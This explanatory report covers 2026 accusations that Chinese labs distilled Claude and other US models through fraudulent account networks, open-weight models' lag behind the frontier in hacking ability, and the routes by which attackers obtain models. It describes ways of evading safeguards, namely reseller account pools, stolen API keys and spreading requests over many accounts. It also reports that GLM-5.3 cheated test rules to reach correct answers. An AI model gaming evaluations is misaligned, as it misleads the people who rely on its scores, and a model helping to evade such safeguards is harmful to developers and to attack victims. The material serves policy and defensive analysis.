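The reasoning accounted for almost all of the gain on the word problems. On MATH, most of the gain came from questions and answers alone, and Gemini's reasoning added less than a point. A student trained only on summaries of the teachers' reasoning still improved noticeably, though less than with the full version. Bare answers from the same models were generally less useful. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. Allouah and colleagues also cite another team that trained a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries.

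The initial scores were so low that some of the improvement probably came from learning to give answers in the format the tests require. The student model was also tiny compared with commercial models, and it had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

A company can try to make its model's answers less useful to copiers. One method, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher away from wording that would help a student learn. Allouah and colleagues proposed a cheaper one that mixes the teacher's predictions with those of a weaker model:

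p_released ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_weak^γ

The larger γ is, the less the released text contains that only the teacher would have written. Earlier researchers had tested such defences on students that gave every example equal weight. A real competitor could pick out the useful ones, so this student gave example *i* the weight:

w_i = exp(η v_i) / Σ_j exp(η v_j)

Here v_i estimates how much the example would reduce the student's errors, and η sets how selective the student is.

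Without a defence, the student reached 57 percent on GSM8K. The teacher was a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Antidistillation sampling cut the student's score to 34 percent if the student weighted all examples equally, but only to 52 percent if it was selective. The cheaper defence cut the score to 39 and 49 percent respectively. Both defences also lowered the teacher's own accuracy from 87 to about 82 percent and made it take 1.6 to 2.9 times as long to answer. A company using either defence would make its product noticeably worse for paying customers while making a determined copier's model only slightly worse.

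### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

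Anthropic gave numbers eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- DeepSeek, with more than 150,000 exchanges, collected reasoning and had Claude grade answers against written criteria. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to reword politically sensitive replies so that they would pass Chinese censorship.
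- Moonshot AI, with more than 3.4 million, concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and the control of computers. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.
- MiniMax, with more than 13 million, wanted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of the infrastructure behind them and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies in the industry. The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

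This is detailed evidence that distillation took place. Anthropic also argued that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it published no measurement of how much distillation improved the resulting models. Anthropic competes with all three laboratories, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

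Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A model trained on Claude's answers to coding questions learns to code, but its training data may contain no refusals. Whether it refuses dangerous requests then depends on its own developer's safety training, as it would if the developer had followed a published recipe.

In a White House memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, science and technology director Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies, Defense One (2026) reported. The government promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, was unimpressed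 by this response.

Kratsios did not present distillation as a complete substitute for research. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*, he argued that distilled models appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He also called distillation a "fragile" foundation, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and doubted that such models would be reliable as defences improved.

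Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the largest campaign so far. In a letter to senators dated 10 June, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The campaign began the day before Kratsios's memo and continued for six weeks after it. In July, in posts quoted by PC Watch, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

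The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the strongest claim in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation, and called it "the critical core" of these companies' development. They based that judgment on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the data. But a company might go to the same trouble for data that was only a useful supplement.

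Another problem with the agencies' account of DeepSeek is that it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025. The agencies are more convincing when they point out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes whatever it paid for other models' outputs, though they don't estimate that amount.

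The accused companies said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, though it had earlier told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not copy reasoning examples from OpenAI. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter (The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". In July, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026)). It added that Chinese models had come out very soon after American ones, presumably meaning that there had been too little time to copy them.

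### Sixteen million exchanges as training data

Lambert guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and he thought ten times that would be reasonable for a bigger effort. The table applies his guess to each company, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accused later.

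| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 14–36 times |

On these figures, MiniMax and Alibaba could each have filled a large fine-tuning set with Claude's output alone. But the number of exchanges probably overstates the number of useful examples, because a model may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, and developers discard a lot of what they collect. Some of the traffic may not have been for training, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. On the other hand, the count leaves out any exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect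 and any with other companies' models.

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and suspected that a small team there had been experimenting. The number of exchanges alone doesn't show that the effect would be negligible, because the developers of s1 and LIMO had greatly improved a model's performance in mathematics with a thousand examples or fewer. A better reason to doubt that the exchanges mattered much is that DeepSeek had long been able to produce its own reasoning examples, and had made 600,000 of them for R1.

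### A head start for reinforcement learning

Lambert's main argument is that distillation helps most at a stage of training that now matters less. Developers use another model's answers mainly for fine-tuning, before large-scale reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, which a developer can't buy from Anthropic. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute.

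A model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from problems it never solves. Some good examples from a stronger model can help it start solving them some of the time. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert therefore expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark. After distillation, the laboratory would still need to do much more to build a model like Kimi K3.

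Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, which suggests that a closed model can also help during reinforcement learning. Lambert replies that the numbers were very small, that grading with another model is messy, and that nobody in DeepSeek's position could afford to use the strongest models this way at scale.

The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that the developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to improve their models by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better. If an open-weight model is a good enough teacher, a laboratory doesn't need fraudulent accounts to get outputs from a closed one. This weakens the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on continued access to Claude or GPT. It doesn't show that they could do without other developers' outputs altogether, and an open-weight teacher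 may itself have been trained on a closed model's outputs.

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra reached much the same conclusion in June 2026, arguing that distilled examples provide a convenient "cold start" but that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. A laboratory without a stronger model to learn from can have its own model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts and repeat. This takes more compute. The harder problems, which a laboratory has to solve itself, are building varied practice tasks and stopping the model from finding ways to cheat on them.

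Millidge's main example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without worked examples of reasoning. This is good evidence that a teacher model isn't necessary at this stage, although the pretraining text for V3, its base model, may have contained other models' writing. Millidge raises a similar doubt about Microsoft's claim that a more recent model learned to reason from scratch, because the internet is now full of models' reasoning. DeepSeek's gains with Qwen2-Math-7B are harder to attribute to other models' reasoning, because Alibaba released that model before there were any reasoning models to learn from.

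Millidge also argues that American laboratories learn from others, as Chinese ones do. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge says they "distill from humans", which costs more than using a model. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, found little sign of a Chinese data industry when he visited most of the country's leading laboratories. Researchers at one laboratory told his group that they had tried Chinese suppliers, but the data was too poor to be worth the money. Xu thinks this is why DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax resorted to distillation. All three are independent, whereas laboratories inside companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from the rest of the business. He expects that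 cutting off distillation would set back Chinese laboratories, especially the independents, but only temporarily, because China could build a data industry much more easily than it could build advanced chipmaking equipment.

The accusation against Alibaba fits this explanation poorly. If Anthropic is right, the biggest user of distillation was a company that had as much data as almost any other in China. Perhaps shopping and payment records don't help train a model to write software, or Claude's answers were cheaper than the alternatives.

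Lambert, Millidge and Xu aren't neutral. Lambert campaigns for open models, Millidge's company, Zyphra, uses distillation, and Xu co-wrote an argument with Lambert against banning open-source AI. But the replications of R1 support several of their specific claims about how training works.

### What would separate the causes

The clearest test would be to train the same base model twice with the same recipe, once on a closed model's outputs and once on examples from human experts or the base model itself. Researchers would have to compare the two versions after reinforcement learning, because a large advantage after fine-tuning might disappear later. They should also record how much compute each version needed, since training on the closed model's outputs might save months of work without changing the final score.

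The closest evidence comes from experiments on R1's method. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on R1's answers worked far better than training it with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. But R1, which was trained on worked examples that came largely from DeepSeek's own models, was barely better at competition mathematics than R1-Zero, which had no such examples. Distillation therefore probably helps small teams more than leading laboratories. Neither comparison covers programming with software tools, the capability MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba mostly wanted from Claude.

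The effect of a published recipe is harder to isolate, because laboratories now know what DeepSeek published. Measuring it would require comparing teams of similar ability that had and hadn't read the paper. The months after o1's release provide a rough substitute, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all worked out a method without a recipe from OpenAI. But if they trained on OpenAI's outputs at the time, as OpenAI staff suspected DeepSeek of doing, their results reflect distillation as well as in-house research.

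Nobody on either side has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much any one campaign improved a model. The Washington think tank SCSP, which collected the accusations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, also acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't show how much of a model's performance comes from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

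Estimates of how much Kimi K3 relied on Fable 5's outputs vary widely. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because it came out too late. Moonshot's training records would show when the company got the data and how much of it was used, but not how good K3 would have been without it.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could check whether that model improved more at the skills MiniMax had collected from Claude than at others. This would be limited evidence, because MiniMax may also have put more of its own research into those skills. Successfully blocking distillation would provide stronger evidence. If Xu is right, laboratories that rely on distillation would slow down for a while and then recover. If distillation is the core of their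 development, they would keep falling further behind, even with every published recipe.

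## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The capability lag is how long it takes for a model that anyone can download to become as good as one that only a closed developer had. Recent estimates vary from three to ten months, mostly because people measure different things.

### Calculating a lag

To calculate a lag, one picks a test and a score *s*, then finds when a closed model and an open-weight model each first reached that score:

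lag(s) = date_open(s) − date_closed(s)

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025.

An open model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (released 20 April 2026) scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 (7 August 2025) scores 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore passed GPT-5's level 8.4 months after GPT-5's release, but was still slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro five months after that model's release. If closed models improved at a steady rate between those two releases, they reached Kimi K2.6's score in late September 2025, almost seven months before Kimi K2.6 came out.

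The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6's could be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, which would place it somewhere between below GPT-5 and above GPT-5.5, a model released three days after it. Some of this uncertainty shifts every model's score in the same direction, so comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the range suggests. Even so, a lag in months is much less exact than the release dates used to calculate it.

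These calculations also leave out capability levels that no open model has reached yet, because they measure only the age of the closed models that today's open models have matched. If closed developers have just made an unusually large advance, the measured lag won't grow until an open model catches up.

### Why the choice of test matters

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, against three closed American models. The scores, in percent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

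| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
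| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Nearly all strong models get nearly every question right on the mathematics test, so it shows no lag even if one exists. PortBench is more informative because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so developers can't have trained on its tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

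A developer can also be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. R1 matched o1 at competition mathematics, but in a later CAISI comparison it solved 17 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 solved 36 percent, and GPT-5 solved 74 percent.

To combine the tests, CAISI puts models and questions on a single scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. It assumes that a model with ability θ_i answers a question of difficulty δ_j correctly with probability:

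p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which means a model 400 points stronger would solve about 91 percent of the questions on which the weaker one had a 50 percent chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

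The measured lag also depends on the token budget and prompt that testers give each model. Lyptus Research measured how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete. When its researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the figure rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Giving one model the smaller budget and another the larger one could therefore create or erase a lag of many months. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

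### General estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. By May 2026, its average for the year so far was four months, or 8 points. The lag had hardly changed, although both open and closed models had improved a great deal. All three ways of dating Kimi K2.6 give a lag longer than the four-month average, so a single model's lag is a poor guide to the trend.

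Another 2026 comparison used 17 benchmarks and about 110 pairs of dates, most of them from Epoch AI's collection. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. This is probably because open developers train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training text. If so, the lag on everyday work may be longer still, because ordinary work resembles the training exercises even less than private tests do.

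The private figure may be somewhat too high, for three reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one of the private mathematics tests, which could have helped a closed model reach a given score early. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so a lucky result is more likely to come from a closed model. Nobody has measured the combined size of these effects. Both the public and private tests show that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

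Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divided the history of language models into three eras, timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each, and found that this time had halved with each era. In the reasoning era, open models caught up 8.5 months after o1-preview's release, with DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. In the current era of models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

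They measured how long an open model takes to match the first closed model of an era, though. By then, the closed developers have usually released better models, so this measure can shorten while the lag behind the current leaders grows. The result also depends on how a match is defined. R1 was 4.3 months behind o1-preview based on the individual scores it matched, but it was still 12 points short on the SemiAnalysis combination of tests, and DeepSeek needed another four months to close that gap. Cloutier and colleagues are also cautious about their own scores. They still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

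The lag also varies by task. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer for people who run models on a home computer than for those who can rent a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

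### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these figures measure the time between releases, but laboratories have their models before they release them. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable.

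Open developers also spend time testing and preparing their models before release, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag. If a closed developer held a finished model for 114 days and an open one held its model for 30, a four-month lag between releases would mean that the open developer was almost seven months behind in its research. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI gave a similar warning with its May estimate, saying that unpublished closed models could make the real lag longer than four months.

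This extra time is relevant to how quickly one laboratory can replicate another's work. It matters less to a company defending its network, because the company can't use an unreleased model to prepare unless the developer grants early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The release date can be ambiguous for open models too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. A developer can monitor and ban users until the weights are out, so the relevant date for misuse is when the weights are released.

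### Testing the ability to hack

Government testers have examined hacking more closely than any other dangerous ability of open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimated that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

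AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a compiled program does. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technically trained person with little security knowledge, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

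The second kind of test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, just under seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for hacking even when new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind.

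AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer tests of this kind. A stall is also hard to interpret because the model may not know how to attack the next machine, or it may lose track of a long plan.

Open models were cheaper to run. The table pairs each one with the closed model that AISI found comparable on the separate tasks.

| Model | Full network attempt (100 million tokens) | Task that both models in the pair always solved |
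|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That would help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but not with tasks that include a step it can't do at all. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

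CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 closely matched AISI's results on separate tasks. CAISI rated the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of a little over four months. The model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exercises in building a working attack.

The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. An open model that is four months behind may already be more useful to someone with bad intentions than a better closed model that blocks the request.

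### Kimi K3 and the size of a gap

In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

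The closed models had only just pulled ahead, so a gap of 44 percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are years behind. In CAISI's test earlier in July, Mythos Preview, announced in April, had scored 57.2 percent, and GPT-5.5, also from April, had scored 40.7 percent. The settings weren't identical, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in that test and 24 percent in the joint test. Still, Kimi K3 scored not far below one of the strongest closed models of three months earlier. When the frontier advances suddenly, a large gap in scores appears long before anyone knows how many months it will last.

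On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding three times in ten that spring, while GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Measured by a single success, an open-weight developer had caught up in about three months. It still trailed in reliability, because only the best closed models completed the attack in most attempts, with six and seven successes in ten.

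Like AISI's other simulated networks at the time, this one had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3. The company said the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real security problems, and had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did less well on other security and coding tests. Fasano and colleagues likened its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3.

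Epoch AI's broader measure showed a larger gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That matches the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos. These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws but weaker at the other skills in the index, as its mixed results on other tests suggest.

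Some of GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its ability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out attacks with several stages, but that it reached some correct answers in other tests by breaking the rules. Scores earned that way are poor measures of the skill being tested. The rule-breaking doesn't undermine results where the attack itself can be checked. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

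In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level and concludes that the lag "has broadly held". Kimi launched about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights came out about five months after.

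*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these results are evidence that the two models are roughly equal, but not that Kimi is better. Neither completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

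A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost about the same, each success on the easiest network would cost about $140. Either way, the cost of running the model would hardly deter a criminal group, though a real network would have people and software trying to stop the attack.

### Making sense of the figures

| Source | What the lag covers | Months |
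|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6–10 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
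| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking on simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 |

Most of the 2026 estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The longest estimate comes from private tests, and the shortest averages come from an index that draws heavily on public tests. About half a year is a reasonable summary of the best open model's lag in hacking, where the testers had no stake in the result and used some tests that developers couldn't have seen.

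A six-month lag is a bigger difference in ability than it used to be. According to Lyptus Research, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimates that open models also lag closed ones by 5.7 months, so the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can. If progress speeds up and the lag stays at six months, open models will fall further behind in ability while still becoming more dangerous.

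None of the estimates shows how soon an open model will match GPT-6 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of late 2026 at some point in 2027, which is consistent with the recent lag but also with a considerably longer one.

### What a lag can reveal about recipes

The lag depends on many factors, including published methods, followers' own research, compute, training data and the outputs of other models. A five-month lag could mean that a developer copied a published method but had to wait for chips, or that it had enough chips but needed the time to work out a secret method.

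The history of the lag is not enough to judge how much recipes matter. The lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1, before anyone could have used the R1 paper, and on the 17 benchmarks it grew after the paper came out. But American laboratories had the paper too, and a recipe that helped everyone equally could make both open and closed models much better without changing the lag. To isolate the paper's effect, we would need to know how far behind the followers would have been without it.

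GLM-5.3 narrows the possible causes a little. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If so, Z.ai greatly improved its model's hacking ability within two months without a new pretraining run. That suggests the improvement came from methods, practice tasks, other models' outputs or compute for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show which of these were responsible.

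A model's uneven abilities can also give clues about how it was trained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at building attacks because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. This explanation fits the scores, but Moonshot may just have put less work into that skill. Moonshot's next version caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so either Moonshot had other ways to train the skill or the filters weren't much of an obstacle.

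Finally, these lags are for open weights, which most of the leading developers release without a full training recipe. Fully documented models such as Olmo 3.1 are further behind. Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have before a capability becomes freely downloadable, but not how much longer they would have if laboratories stopped publishing their methods.

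## How states and criminal groups obtain capable models

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year. Someone who wants AI for spying, propaganda or fraud can therefore choose between a stronger model that its developer monitors and a slightly weaker one they can run privately. They can also fine-tune a downloaded model for a particular job, or train a model from scratch. Published recipes help most with training from scratch, which known spies and criminals have done least.

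### Four routes compared

The costs in the table cover computing only, at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

| Route | Money | Skill | Time | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a closed service | Usage fees, or nothing with stolen access | Little | Minutes | The developer, which receives every request |
| Download weights | Nothing extra for a small model on a home computer; about $16 an hour for a large one | Setting up a server | Hours | Probably nobody, or a cloud company if the user rents chips |
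| Fine-tune downloaded weights | About $14 to $294,000 | Choosing examples and checking results | Hours to weeks | The same as for downloading |
| Train from scratch | Millions for the final run, perhaps tens of millions with experiments | An experienced research team | Months to years | Chip suppliers and cloud companies |

The figure of $16 an hour, or about $380 a day, comes from *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, a page where the Russian bank Sberbank gives sample commands for running its 432-billion-weight model on eight chips. The low figure for fine-tuning covers s1's 26-minute run, and the high one covers DeepSeek's work to turn V3 into R1. Neither includes failed attempts. The figures for training from scratch come from V3.

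A closed service seems the riskiest choice for states and criminal groups because its developer can watch for abuse. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Some safeguards have also become much harder to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of the newer one. But AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, and a ban does little to stop someone who has many accounts.

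Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers were using software to register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and spread requests over many accounts. One group linked to China had tools for pooling Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts.

Attackers can also steal access to closed models. Companies that build products on Claude or GPT hold a key, a kind of password that lets their software send requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a thief can sell the key or use it at the owner's expense, and that the requests then appear to come from the owner. Suspicion can therefore fall on the owner first. In one case from the report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys.

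A model can't break into a network on its own. It needs software that lets it run other programs, keep track of its progress and divide up the work. Anthropic found that free, publicly available software now does much of this, and that several of the groups it investigated were using it. This form of openness is separate from recipes and weights, and it helps attackers whichever route they take to obtain a model.

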